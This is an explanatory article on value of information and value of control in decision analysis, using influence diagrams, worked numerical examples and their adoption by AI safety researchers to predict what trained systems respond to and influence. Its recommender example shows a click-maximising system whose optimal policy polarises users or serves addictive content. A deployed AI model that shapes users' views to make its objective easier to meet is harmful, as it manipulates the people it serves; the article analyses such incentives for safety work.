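# Value of Control and Value of Information, and Why Neither Directly Predicts Unsafe Behaviour

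## Decision problems, influence diagrams and interventions

Value of information and value of control are two measures from decision analysis, which applies probability theory to practical choices under uncertainty. The value of information is what a decision-maker would gain by learning an uncertain quantity before making a decision, and the value of control is what she would gain by choosing how that quantity is determined. Decision analysts use both to check their models and to find the uncertainties that deserve further work.

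AI safety researchers have also taken up these two measures to try to predict what a system trained to maximise some objective will respond to and what it will change, ideally before anyone runs it. Neither measure predicts this directly, because each describes how much the system would gain from an ability it may not have. Understanding this problem and the concepts researchers have proposed instead requires some vocabulary from decision theory and the study of causation.

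### Choices, uncertainty and utility

In the scheme that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, a decision problem consists of acts, possible states of the world and consequences. The decision-maker chooses the act but not the state, and the two together determine the consequence. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, repeat Savage's example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be bad. He can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. If the egg is good, using the bowl or the saucer gives a six-egg omelette, though the saucer then needs washing, and throwing the egg away gives a five-egg omelette and wastes a good egg. If the egg is bad, breaking it into the bowl ruins the other five, while the other two acts still give a five-egg omelette.

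To compare the acts, the cook needs a number for how good each consequence is. That number is its utility. Suppose he puts a six-egg omelette at 6, a five-egg omelette at 5 and no omelette at 0, and takes off half a point for washing a saucer. If one egg in five is bad, the bowl yields 6 four times in five and nothing otherwise, which averages 4.8. The saucer averages 5.3, and the bin yields 5 either way. Such an average, in which each utility counts in proportion to its probability, is the expected utility of the act:

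EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(act, state), summed over the possible states.

In standard decision theory, the cook should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which here is using the saucer. If fewer than one egg in ten were bad, it would be using the bowl.

A single list of acts and states becomes unwieldy for larger problems, so analysts describe the situation with variables instead. The decision-maker picks the value of a decision variable. All other variables are uncertain variables, which her choices affect indirectly or not at all. For example, the condition of the egg and the number of eggs in the omelette are both uncertain variables, but the cook's choices affect only the second.

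A decision-maker often learns something before choosing. The cook, for example, might sniff the egg. He then needs a policy, which is a rule that gives a choice for each thing he may observe. One policy is to put the egg in the bowl if it smells fresh and in the bin if it does not. A policy may involve chance, such as a coin toss. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility, and a problem can have several.

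### Influence diagrams

The traditional picture of a decision problem is a tree with a separate branch for every way events might unfold, so it grows quickly. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting there. The region had too many scenarios for a conventional tree, and the analysts wanted a smaller one with fewer probabilities to assess. They found that the diagrams also helped experts and policy makers talk to each other. Ronald Howard and James Matheson gave the method its general form later in the decade. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, describes their invention as a graphical language in which both professionals and lay people could specify a decision problem.

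An influence diagram is a graph with nodes for decisions, uncertain variables and utility. Analysts usually draw decisions as rectangles and uncertain variables as ovals, while the shape for utility varies. Arrows join the nodes, and following them never leads back to the starting node. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its descendants are the nodes reachable from it by following arrows.

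Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives an example with four nodes. A woman must put down a deposit on a holiday activity, and her satisfaction will depend on the activity and the weather. Arrows run from both to her satisfaction, which is the utility node. Another arrow runs from the weather to a long-range forecast. The last arrow, from the forecast to the choice of activity, is different because it enters a decision. Such an arrow is called an information link, and it shows what the decision-maker observes before she chooses. She will have seen the forecast, but she will not yet know the weather, because no arrow runs from the weather to the activity.

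Shachter warns against reading information links as showing what the decision "depends upon". A good choice of activity depends on everything in the diagram, including how reliable the forecast is and how much she dislikes rain. An information link also does not guarantee that she will use what she sees, since she can ignore the forecast if one activity is best in any weather.

A diagram also leaves out the numbers, so the same four nodes and arrows can represent a forecast that is nearly always right or one that is no better than guesswork. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates the graph, which has only the structure, from the model, which adds a set of possible values for each variable and a probability distribution for each variable other than the decisions. The policy supplies the distributions for the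 decisions. Calculating an expected utility requires the whole model, but some conclusions follow from the arrows alone, whatever the numbers, by a test known as d-separation.

Many questions about causes are easier to answer with a more explicit model. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives each variable except the decision a structural function, a rule that determines the variable's value from its direct causes and a random background term. These terms, one for each variable, are independent of one another and are the only source of randomness. For example, the forecast's structural function might set it equal to the weather unless its background term takes the value *error*. Choosing a policy gives the decision a function too, which settles the probability of every event in the model.

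This way of modelling assumes that arrows represent causal influence, which they need not do in an ordinary influence diagram. Heckerman and Shachter (1994) illustrate this in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* with a bet on a fair coin. A diagram with nodes for the bet and for winning, but none for the coin, needs no arrow from the bet to winning, because the chance of winning is one half whichever side the gambler calls. Yet on any given toss, the call determines whether he wins. In a causal influence diagram, all arrows except those into decisions must represent causal influence. Decision analysts have often required this only for variables downstream of a decision. The AI safety work requires it throughout the diagram because some of its questions concern upstream causes.

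### Observing a variable and setting it

In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2010) recall that causality was long "taboo" in decision analysis. They find this ironic, since the whole field can be viewed as working out which interventions to make in the world. The field still needed to distinguish between seeing that a variable has some value and making it have that value.

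Shachter's teaching example is a fuel tank and its gauge. A full tank is necessary to complete a journey, and the gauge indicates whether the tank is full, so one arrow runs from the tank to the gauge and another from the tank to the journey. Suppose the tank is full half the time and the gauge is right nine times in ten, whether the tank is full or not. A driver who reads "full" should raise her probability of a full tank from 0.5 to 0.9, and should also be more confident of completing the journey. If she instead opens the dashboard and pushes the needle to "full", the probability stays at 0.5, because the needle's position no longer depends on the tank and so is not evidence about it.

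Frequencies alone would not reveal the difference. Shachter draws a second graph in which the arrow runs from the gauge to the tank, and it fits exactly the same probabilities as the first. Read causally, the second graph implies that moving the gauge's needle would fill the tank. Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 paper gives the example of smoking and lung cancer, which are correlated. If smoking causes the cancer, taking it up raises a person's risk, but if a gene caused both the cancer and the desire to smoke, taking it up would not change the risk.

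Setting a variable is called an intervention, which can be forced or soft. A forced intervention replaces the variable's structural function with a constant. For example, forcing the gauge to read "full" makes the needle point there whatever the tank contains, and removes the arrow from the tank to the gauge in the graph. All other mechanisms stay the same, so the intervention can affect the variable's descendants but not its causes. A soft intervention gives the variable a new structural function that may still use the same parents. If a mechanic recalibrates the gauge so that it never errs, its reading still depends on the tank. *Causal Structure Learning with Recommendation System* (2022) likens a recommender's influence on its users to a soft intervention, since a recommendation typically changes the probability of an outcome given its causes without determining the outcome.

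Real actions seldom change only one mechanism. Heckerman and Shachter (1995) give the example of giving a person a large sum of money and telling them it is stolen. The money makes the person wealthy, but for most people, knowing it is stolen also affects their happiness, so this is not an intervention on wealth alone. Shachter and Heckerman mention a software upgrade that fixes old bugs and introduces new ones. An analyst can define an intervention in a model to change only one mechanism, but that does not mean anyone could carry it out.

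### From giving advice to predicting behaviour

Influence diagrams were meant to help people make decisions. An analyst would draw the diagram with a client, work out the optimal policy and recommend it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe their own use of the diagrams as an inversion of that perspective. The analyst draws the situation in which a machine learning system operates, puts the system's training objective in the utility node, and treats the optimal policies as a forecast of what the system will do.

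The forecast assumes that the system is competent. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) note that this kind of analysis needs no knowledge of how a system works inside, only that it is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals, and they call the resulting predictions imperfect. They also stress that incentives are specific to a goal in a particular environment. A pilot and an autopilot both have an incentive to move to a safe altitude, but a safe altitude for a helicopter differs from one for an aeroplane.

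The analyst must also know what causes what. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this requirement in *Agent Incentives*, but they think it is easier to meet for artificial systems than for most subjects, because many of the causal relationships follow from the designers' choices. Safety researchers still use this framework. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

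### A recommender with two kinds of post

Content recommendation is a standard example in this literature. *Discovering Agents* (2022) describes the worry that a recommender may nudge users towards more extreme views, because people with such views are easier to predict and so easier to supply with content they will click on. In the *Agent Incentives* version, an algorithm chooses posts to maximise clicks, but its designers want it to suit the user's interests without using polarising material to make the user's clicks more predictable.

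In a smaller version, a recommender makes one decision, D: whether to show a user a post about sport or one about politics. It does not observe the user's taste, T, which is for sport with probability q and for politics otherwise. The post polarises the user (O = 1) if it is about politics; otherwise the user is not polarised (O = 0). The utility U, which stands for clicks, is 1 if the post matches the user's taste and 0 if not, plus 0.5 if the user is polarised.

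The diagram has four nodes and four arrows, which run from the decision D to O, from D to U, from O to U and from T to U. The choice of post therefore affects clicks in two ways, directly through its match with the user's taste and indirectly, via O, through polarisation. No arrow enters D, so the recommender chooses without observing any other variable, and no arrow enters T, so nothing in the model changes what the user likes.

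The two structural functions that matter are short:

- O = 1 if D is politics, and O = 0 if D is sport.
- U = 1 + 0.5 × O if D matches T, and U = 0.5 × O if it does not.

Together they give the clicks for each combination of post and taste. Weighting these clicks by the probability of each taste gives the expected utilities.

| Post shown | Clicks if taste is sport (probability q) | Clicks if taste is politics (probability 1 − q) | Expected utility |
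|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1 | 0 | q |
| Politics | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 − q |

With no information link, a policy is either a single choice of post or a lottery between the two. A lottery cannot do better than the better post, because its expected utility lies between those of the two posts. Politics is therefore optimal when 1.5 − q > q, that is, when q < 0.75. Sport is optimal when q > 0.75, and the two tie at q = 0.75.

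If q = 0.6, the user probably prefers sport, and a sport post has an expected utility of 0.6. A politics post has an expected utility of 0.9, made up of 0.4 from the chance that it matches the user's taste and 0.5 from polarisation. The optimal policy therefore shows politics, which gives the recommender its maximum expected utility. Without the polarisation term, the expected utilities would be 0.6 for sport and 0.4 for politics, and the optimal policy would show sport.

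Forcing O to 0 means supposing that the user stays unpolarised whatever she sees. This removes the arrow from D to O and leaves her taste and the post unchanged. A soft intervention on O would instead replace the rule linking posts to polarisation, for instance with one on which sport posts polarise and politics posts do not. The recommender can do neither. It can only pick a post, and the existing rule then determines whether the user is polarised. Observing O also differs from intervening on it. An outsider who finds the user polarised can infer that she saw a politics post, but polarising her by other means would not change which post she saw.

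The details of such an example affect which policies are optimal. In a related example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), the algorithm infers the user's preference from past interactions, which the diagram shows as an information link from the preference to the decision. The user watches anything that either matches her preference or is addictive, so two policies are optimal, one that satisfies the preference and one that always serves addictive content. In the two-post case at q = 0.6 there is no such tie, and the recommender shows politics although it has no information about the individual user.

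So the calculation yields a post and a number. It does not show a designer or regulator which variables the system will respond to and which it will influence.

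## Value of information: the worth of knowing before acting

At q = 0.6 the recommender shows a politics post to a user who probably prefers sport, because it has to choose without seeing her taste. The value of information is how many more clicks it would collect on average if it could see her taste first.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set out the general method in "Information Value Theory" in 1966 (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). He objected that Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone. If losing all one's assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. Howard argued that no such theory could capture how much an uncertainty matters to a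 decision-maker, because it leaves out what she stands to gain or lose. Statisticians had already begun to take consequences into account. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer studied the economics of sampling, or whether a sample is worth its cost.

### The clairvoyant

Howard imagined a perfect clairvoyant who offers to tell a decision-maker the value of an uncertain variable X before the decision is made. He asked how much the decision-maker should be willing to pay for that information.

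Without the clairvoyant, she takes the choice d with the highest expected utility, which gives her max_d E[U | d]. With him, she hears the value x and takes the best choice for that value, which gives her max_d E[U | d, x]. She does not yet know which value she will hear, so she averages over all of them, using her present probabilities for X. Howard's reason for using these is that, until the clairvoyant speaks, her only basis for predicting what he will tell her is what she already believes. The value of information is the difference:

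VoI(X) = Σ P(x) × max_d E[U | d, x] − max_d E[U | d], summed over the possible values x.

For the recommender, X is the user's taste, T. If the user likes sport, the best post is about sport and gets 1 click. If she likes politics, the best post is about politics and gets 1.5 clicks. A recommender that knows T therefore averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2 clicks, against 0.9 for one that has to show everyone politics, so knowing T is worth 0.3 clicks.

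The same calculation works for any q. The informed recommender averages 1.5 − 0.5q clicks, and the uninformed one averages the larger of q and 1.5 − q. The value of knowing T is therefore 0.5q when q is at most 0.75, and 1.5 × (1 − q) above that. It peaks at 0.375 clicks when q = 0.75, where the two posts tie. Shannon's measure peaks at q = 0.5, where the user's taste carries one bit of information but knowing it is worth only 0.25 clicks. Knowing it is worth 50% more at q = 0.75, although it carries only about 0.81 bits there.

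The formula assumes that the decision does not affect X. The recommender could not learn O, whether the user ends up polarised, before choosing a post, because O depends on the post. An information link from O to D would also create a loop in the diagram. Shachter and Heckerman avoid this problem by treating the rule that links a variable to its causes as an uncertain variable. The decision does not affect the rule, so a clairvoyant could report in advance whether a politics post would polarise this particular user. The recommender's model already includes that rule with certainty, so the report would have no value.

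### Imperfect information

Most real sources are less reliable than a clairvoyant. Howard puts this down to statistical effects in nature, or to "incompetence or mendacity" in the source. The calculation needs only one more ingredient, which is the probability of each possible signal given each value of X. Bayes' rule then gives the decision-maker's new probabilities for X after any signal y, and the formula keeps its shape:

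VoI(Y) = Σ P(y) × max_d E[U | d, y] − max_d E[U | d], summed over the possible signals y.

Statisticians call this quantity the expected value of sample information when Y is a sample, and the expected value of perfect information when Y reveals X exactly.

Suppose the recommender can see the answer to a one-question survey about the user's taste, and the answer is right with probability a, whichever taste she has. If it follows the survey, it expects 0.6 × (a + 0.5 × (1 − a)) clicks from users who like sport and 0.4 × 1.5a from users who like politics, for a total of 0.3 + 0.9a. If it ignores the survey and shows everyone politics, it expects 0.9. So it should follow the survey only if a is greater than two thirds. If a = 0.8, following the survey yields an expected 1.02 clicks, so the survey is worth 0.12 clicks.

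With a = 0.6, the survey is worth nothing, although its answer is still evidence about the user. An answer of "sport" raises the probability that she likes sport from 0.6 to about 0.69. Sport becomes the better post only when that probability reaches 0.75, so the recommender would show politics after either answer.

### Howard's bidding problem

In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. It chooses a bid b to maximise its expected profit, but is unsure of its own cost c and the lowest rival bid r. It takes c to be uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that every value in that range is equally likely, and r to be uniform between 0 and 2. c and r are independent, and neither depends on b. If b is below r, the company wins and makes a profit of b − c. Otherwise it makes nothing.

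With no further information, the company wins with probability (2 − b)/2 and expects a cost of 1/2 if it does. Its expected profit is therefore (b − 1/2) × (2 − b)/2. This is zero at b = 1/2 and b = 2 and highest halfway between them, so the best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 9/32, or 27/96.

If the clairvoyant reveals the cost c, then c replaces 1/2 in that expression. The best bid becomes the midpoint between c and 2, which is 1 + c/2, and the expected profit becomes (2 − c)²/8. The average of this profit over all the costs the clairvoyant might report is 28/96.

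If he reveals the rival bid r instead, the company can win whenever it likes by bidding just under r. It should do so if r is above its expected cost of 1/2, and otherwise stay out. Its expected profit is r − 1/2 when it bids and zero when it stays out, which averages to 54/96 over r.

If he reveals both, the company bids just under r whenever r is above c and is certain to make r − c. Its expected profit is 56/96.

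| What the company knows | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5/4 | 27/96 | – |
| Own cost c | 1 + c/2 | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| Lowest rival bid r | Just under r if r > 1/2, otherwise no bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | Just under r if r > c, otherwise no bid | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Knowing the rival bid r is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost c, although the bid's range is only twice as wide. Howard explains that knowing r lets the company decide whether it gets the contract, whereas knowing c only helps it avoid contracts that would lose money.

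Howard meant this value as a limit on spending. A cost accountant can't tell the company more about its cost than a clairvoyant could, so the company should not pay an accountant anything close to 1/96. Howard compares the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, an ideal engine that no one can build but that engineers use as a standard for real ones. In 1968, James Matheson extended the idea from facts to analysis, using the same bidding problem to work out how much computation a company should pay for before it decides.

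The value of several pieces of information together also cannot be found by adding their separate values. Knowing the cost alone is worth 1/96 and knowing the rival bid alone is worth 27/96, but knowing both is worth 29/96. A company that knows only the rival bid makes two kinds of mistake. It takes some contracts with r above 1/2 that turn out to cost more than r, and it declines some with r below 1/2 that it could have carried out at a profit. Each kind costs it 1/96 on average, and learning c prevents both. Knowing the cost is therefore worth 2/96 to a company that already knows the rival bid, twice what it is worth to one that does not. The sum can also be too high, since two clairvoyants who both reveal r are together worth no more than one.

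These figures are all averages over the possible outcomes. In a 1967 sequel, Howard worked out the full spread of outcomes and found that information can leave the company worse off in a particular case. Learning its cost lowers the company's profit in 7 cases out of 32 and makes no difference in 19. For instance, a company that learns its cost is low will bid less than 5/4, which reduces its profit if 5/4 would have won anyway. Learning the rival bid lowers its profit in one case in 16, when it wins a contract that costs more than it bid. Without this information it could not have lost money, since a bid of 5/4 exceeds every possible cost. Learning both facts never lowers its profit.

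### Why free information cannot hurt on average

None of the expected values above is negative. For a single decision-maker who maximises expected utility and pays nothing for the information, this is a theorem, and the proof is short. Let d* be her best choice without the signal Y. After seeing any particular signal y, she can still choose d*, so her best choice at that point does at least as well:

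max_d E[U | d, y] ≥ E[U | d*, y], for every y.

If we weight both sides by the probability of y and sum over all y, the left side becomes her expected utility with the signal. The right side becomes E[U | d*], her expected utility without it, because averaging the expected utility of d* over all possible signals gives its expected utility before any signal arrives. The value of information is the difference between the two sides, so it is zero or more. It is zero when d* is still a best choice after every possible signal, and in some diagrams we can establish this from the arrows alone.

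Philosophers usually call the result Good's theorem, after a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989), also credits Savage with a proof in 1954. Good wanted to explain why a rational person should gather free evidence and use it rather than ignore it. Janina Hosiasson had published a forerunner of his argument in 1931 (Torsell, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, 2024). Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had proved the result in a note published decades later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

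The preamble printed with Ramsey's note describes collecting evidence as gambling with one's expectation. The recommender example shows why the gamble is a good one. The graph of the recommender's best expected clicks against q is a lopsided V, falling from 1.5 at q = 0 to 0.75 at q = 0.75 and then rising to 1 at q = 1. When the recommender sees the user's taste, its probability for sport moves from 0.6 to either 0 or 1. Weighting the expected clicks at those two ends by their probabilities gives an average of 1.2, which lies on the straight line joining the ends, above the V. A less reliable signal moves the probability less, but the average probability is still 0.6. Because a V never rises above a line joining two of its points, seeing the signal first never lowers the recommender's expected clicks.

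The proof depends on several assumptions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" without them. One assumption is that the decision-maker can ignore what she learns. Suppose the recommender's designers had hard-wired it to follow the survey, and the survey were right only six times in ten. Its expected number of clicks would then be 0.84, 0.06 less than without the survey. Similarly, a person who knows she will overreact to a piece of news may have good reason not to hear it.

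The formula also assumes that observing a variable changes only the decision-maker's beliefs. If the survey question irritates users so much that they click less, the recommender can lose more from asking than it gains from the answer. The formula does not include this loss unless the analyst adds it.

The same problem arises when other people find out what the decision-maker knows. Howard gives the rivals' lowest bid a fixed distribution, which is reasonable if they don't know that the company has a source. If they instead hear of it and cut their prices until their lowest bid is uniform between 0 and 1, the company still bids just under r whenever r is above 1/2, but its expected profit is only 12/96, less than half of what it made with no source. It would do better if it could convince its rivals that it knew nothing. The harm comes from their reaction, so a secret source would still be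 worth 27/96. *Competitive Bidding with Disparate Information* drops the fixed distribution and analyses bidding as a game, in which two parties with different information about a prize each choose a bid that takes the other's strategy into account.

The theorem also depends on how the decision-maker represents her uncertainty. In Good's version, she learns facts for certain. Graves extends it to evidence that only shifts her probabilities, such as a glimpse of something in poor light. The theorem is harder to extend to people whose beliefs are too vague for a single probability, such as someone who can only put the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that under the plausible existing decision theories for such people, free evidence is not always worth having. They find this puzzling, because it also seems irrational to pay to avoid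 evidence. They note that the result depends on how people should plan a series of choices, which is disputed.

### When the gain is also the price

The formula gives the gain in expected utility, but a clairvoyant's fee would be in money. The utility of Howard's company is its profit, so its gain is already in money. A fee of f reduces profit by f in every outcome, so the company should pay any fee up to the expected gain. The company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average amount of money.

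The calculation is less simple for other people. Suppose a woman has $100 and her utility is the square root of her wealth. She can bet on a coin toss that pays her $300 if she wins and costs her $100 if she loses. Betting leaves her with either $400 or nothing, for an expected utility of 10, the same as keeping her $100. If a clairvoyant first tells her the result for free, she bets only when she will win, and her expected utility rises to 15.

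A sure $225 would also give her a utility of 15. Decision analysts call this sum her certain equivalent, the guaranteed amount that she values as much as the gamble. Without the clairvoyant, her certain equivalent was $100. She should pay him at most $93.75, which would leave her with $306.25 or $6.25 and bring her expected utility back to 10. This limit is lower than the $125 difference between her certain equivalents because the fee makes her poorer, and a poorer person with this utility function is more averse to risk. A risk-neutral person would pay at most $50, since she would take the bet anyway and the clairvoyant would save her $100 half the time.

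Subtraction still works for one kind of risk aversion, the kind described by an exponential utility function, u(w) = −e^(−w/ρ). With this function, a person's attitude to a gamble does not depend on how rich she is. The constant ρ is her risk tolerance, and a larger value means she minds risk less. A fee of f multiplies the utility of every outcome by the same factor, e^(f/ρ), so it does not change which choice is best. It also lowers her certain equivalent by exactly f. The most she should pay for information is therefore the difference between her certain equivalents with and without it. Shachter and Heckerman restrict themselves to risk-neutral and exponential decision-makers so that they can price any change to a decision problem by evaluating the diagram with and without the change and subtracting.

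### Two decision problems

The value of information therefore compares the decision problem a decision-maker is in with one that differs in whether she observes a variable before choosing. The recommender is in the problem with no arrow from T to D, where it shows politics to everyone, whatever their taste. It would gain 0.3 if someone gave it access to T. A recommender that already had access would lose the same 0.3 if someone took that access away.

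With access to T, the recommender would show sport to the 60 per cent of users who like it and polarise only the other 40 per cent, whereas it now polarises all of them. We cannot infer these proportions from the figure of 0.3, since a different recommender could gain 0.3 from information that led it to polarise more people. Because the value is positive, every optimal policy would use T if the recommender had access to it. A policy that ignored T would still earn at most 0.9 clicks. But this does not mean that the recommender responds to T in the problem it actually faces, where it cannot see T. Researchers call that separate property, responding to T in the actual problem, a response incentive.

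It also does not follow that the recommender will try to find out what its users like, because its only decision is which post to show. To predict whether it would if it could, an analyst has to add a second decision, such as whether to run a survey first, and specify how many clicks the survey would lose. If the survey is right eight times in ten, the optimal policy in this larger problem is to run it whenever it loses less than 0.12 clicks per user.

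## Value of control: the worth of setting a variable

A recommender given each user's taste could average 1.2 clicks but no more, because three users in five prefer sport and never give a post more than one click. If every user preferred politics, it would average 1.5. The value of control measures this kind of gain, which comes from setting a variable instead of learning its value.

### The wizard

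A wizard can change the value of a variable, which a clairvoyant can only report. O'Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?*, a chapter for managers, describes a wizard who can perform "one specific miracle". Shachter and Heckerman define the value of control as the most a decision-maker should pay a wizard to control the distribution of an uncertain variable in the best possible way. For a risk-neutral decision-maker, the value of control is again the gain in expected utility, which for the recommender is a number of clicks.

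The wizard lets the decision-maker choose two things together, her policy π and a new structural function g for the variable X. In the definition that Everitt and colleagues use in *Agent Incentives*, her gain is:

VoC(X) = max E[U | π, g] over all π and g − max E[U | π] over all π.

The new function can use only the direct causes and the random background term that X already has. The user's taste, T, has no direct causes in the diagram, so the wizard can pick any taste. If he picks sport, the best post gets 1 click, and if he picks politics, it gets 1.5. He should therefore make the user like politics. At q = 0.6 the gain is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 clicks, twice the 0.3 clicks that knowing T is worth. Controlling another variable could not be worth more, since no post gets more than 1.5 clicks.

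Control can be valuable even when there is nothing to learn. If q = 1, the user is certain to like sport, so a clairvoyant is worth nothing to the recommender. A wizard who changed her taste to politics would still raise the recommender's clicks from 1 to 1.5.

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), which gave an algorithm for finding the optimal policy directly from a diagram, without building a decision tree. An analyst can use such an algorithm to value information by adding an arrow into a decision and solving the diagram again, or to value control by turning an uncertain variable into a decision and doing the same. Shachter also noted that controlling a variable can help only if arrows lead from it to a utility node. Everitt and colleagues later sharpened this necessary condition into an exact test.

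In 1990 James Matheson discussed information and control together in a chapter on influence diagrams. Ezawa (1994), in *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams*, repeats one of his examples. A decision-maker can send a landing craft to Mars or Venus, and the mission succeeds with probability 0.6 either way. A success is worth 50 on Mars and 100 on Venus, while a failure is worth 10 on Mars and −10 on Venus. Venus has the higher expected value, 56 compared with 34 for Mars.

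A clairvoyant who says whether the mission will succeed lets her choose Venus before a success and Mars before a failure. She then expects 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64, compared with 56 without help, so the information is worth 8. A wizard who guarantees success lets her choose Venus and get 100, so control is worth 44.

Information has value only if the decision-maker is willing to change her decision. The O'Reilly chapter states that the same is true of control, but control can have value even when the decision stays the same. The craft goes to Venus with or without the wizard, and he is still worth 44. The recommender, too, shows politics both before and after the wizard changes the user's taste.

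### Forcing a value, choosing a rule and hearing good news

Most variables have causes, unlike T, and the analyst then has to specify what the wizard may do to them. Shachter and Heckerman distinguish three quantities for a variable X:

- The value of do is the gain from forcing X to its single best value, whatever its causes.
- The value of control is the gain from giving X the best structural function, which can set X differently for different values of its causes.
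- The value of revelation is the gain in expected utility from learning that X has its best value when nobody has intervened.

Shachter and Heckerman credit Ronald Howard with the idea of revelation, which avoids having to imagine cumbersome or implausible interventions. They find revelation hard to describe as a price, because the decision-maker only observes her good luck. Like the value of information, it makes sense only for variables that her decisions do not affect.

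The calculation of the value of information includes the value of revelation. In the space example, news of a success raises the expected value from 56 to 100, a gain of 44, and news of a failure lowers it to 10, a loss of 46. The value of information is the average of these changes weighted by their probabilities, 0.6 × 44 − 0.4 × 46 = 8. Ezawa calls each change a value of evidence and defines the value of control as the largest of them. This definition is correct for the space mission, but for some other variables the largest value of evidence differs from the worth of setting the variable. A later paper, *Evidence propagation and value of evidence on influence diagrams*, calls the largest value of evidence the value of revelation and discusses how it relates to control.

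The value of do and the value of control differ in Shachter and Heckerman's example of a company that chooses its inventory after seeing a forecast of demand but before seeing demand itself. Forcing the forecast to read "highest demand" would not bring in any customers and would make the forecast uninformative, so the value of do is zero. Control has value because the company would gain from a better rule linking the forecast to demand. If the forecast has as many possible values as demand, the wizard can give each level of demand its own forecast, and controlling the forecast is then worth as much as clairvoyance about demand. A forecast that could only read "high" or "low" could not distinguish ten levels of demand.

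The survey about the user's taste works the same way. When its answer is right 80% of the time, the recommender averages 1.02 clicks. A wizard who made the answer always right would raise this to 1.2, so controlling the answer is worth 0.18 clicks. If a clairvoyant revealed the user's taste in addition to the survey, that would also be worth 0.18 clicks. Making the answer always wrong would be worth the same amount, because a recommender that knew this would show the opposite post.

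If he instead forced the answer to be "sport" for everyone, the recommender would fall back to 0.9 clicks, 0.12 fewer than it gets from the ordinary survey. The value of do is therefore zero only if the recommender can decline the intervention. A solver that only compared the two diagrams would return −0.12.

Shachter and Heckerman use income tax as an example of a variable for which all three values can differ. Choosing to pay no tax makes a person better off, but learning that she will pay none is often bad news, because it makes it more likely that she has lost her job.

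Suppose a woman has a job with probability 0.8. The job pays 100, and without it she has no income. Her tax bill is 30 if she has the job and 0 otherwise, so she expects to keep 56. The wizard can set the bill at 0, 20 or 30, but if she has the job and her bill is 0, the tax office will audit her, which costs her 40.

| Change | Tax bill | Expected amount kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 with the job, 0 without | 56 | – |
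| Best forced value (do) | 20 in either case | 60 | 4 |
| Best rule (control) | 20 with the job, 0 without | 64 | 8 |
| Best news (revelation) | She learns that it will be 30 | 70 | 14 |

The value of control is higher than the value of do because the best bill depends on whether she has the job. The value of revelation is higher than both because a bill of 30 means that she has the job, and a wizard who controls only her tax cannot give her a job. If the wizard could set the bill to zero without an audit, zero would be the best bill at either income, and the values of do and control would both be 24.

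Shachter and Heckerman make the same point about a company's sales when the quality of its product also affects profit. High sales are evidence of high quality unless someone has forced them up. Control over sales would let the company choose how sales depend on quality, and this could again be worth a different amount.

### When the three values agree

The values of do, control and revelation are equal for a variable with no causes in the diagram, such as product quality in Shachter and Heckerman's example. A rule for setting such a variable has no causes to depend on, so choosing a rule is the same as choosing a value. Learning the variable's value also gives no evidence about anything upstream. The user's taste has no causes in the diagram, so all three values are 0.6 when q = 0.6.

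They are also equal for a variable with causes if its direct causes carry no further information about utility once the variable is known. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate this with a contagious disease. In their diagram, exposure affects health only through infection, so a person who knows whether she is infected learns nothing more about her health by finding out whether she was exposed.

To see why this makes the three values equal, write Y for the direct causes of X. The condition implies that the expected utility given X and Y depends only on X:

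E[U | x, y] = E[U | x], for every x and y.

Observing a good value of X may still change the decision-maker's beliefs about Y, but those beliefs no longer affect her expected utility. Observing the value is therefore worth as much as forcing it. The best value of X is also the same for every value of Y, so a rule that adapts X to Y cannot improve on a fixed value of X.

The tax example does not meet the condition because the woman's income affects how much she keeps both directly and through her tax. Shachter and Heckerman point out that the three values would be equal if she observed her income first. She could then learn nothing new about her income from her tax bill, and the best bill for that income would be a single number.

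The condition is harder to check when a problem has several decisions and observations, because a later decision may respond to X or to its causes. Shachter and Heckerman suggest working backwards from the last decision and replacing each decision with a fixed policy.

### How control compares with the alternatives

The value of control is never negative, because the wizard can always keep X's existing structural function. It is also at least as large as the value of do, because he can choose a function that gives X the same value whatever its causes. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues compare the two using the example of a system that recommends a calorie intake based on a step count. Forcing the count to a fixed number is worth nothing, but improving the tracker's firmware can be valuable because it makes the count more accurate.

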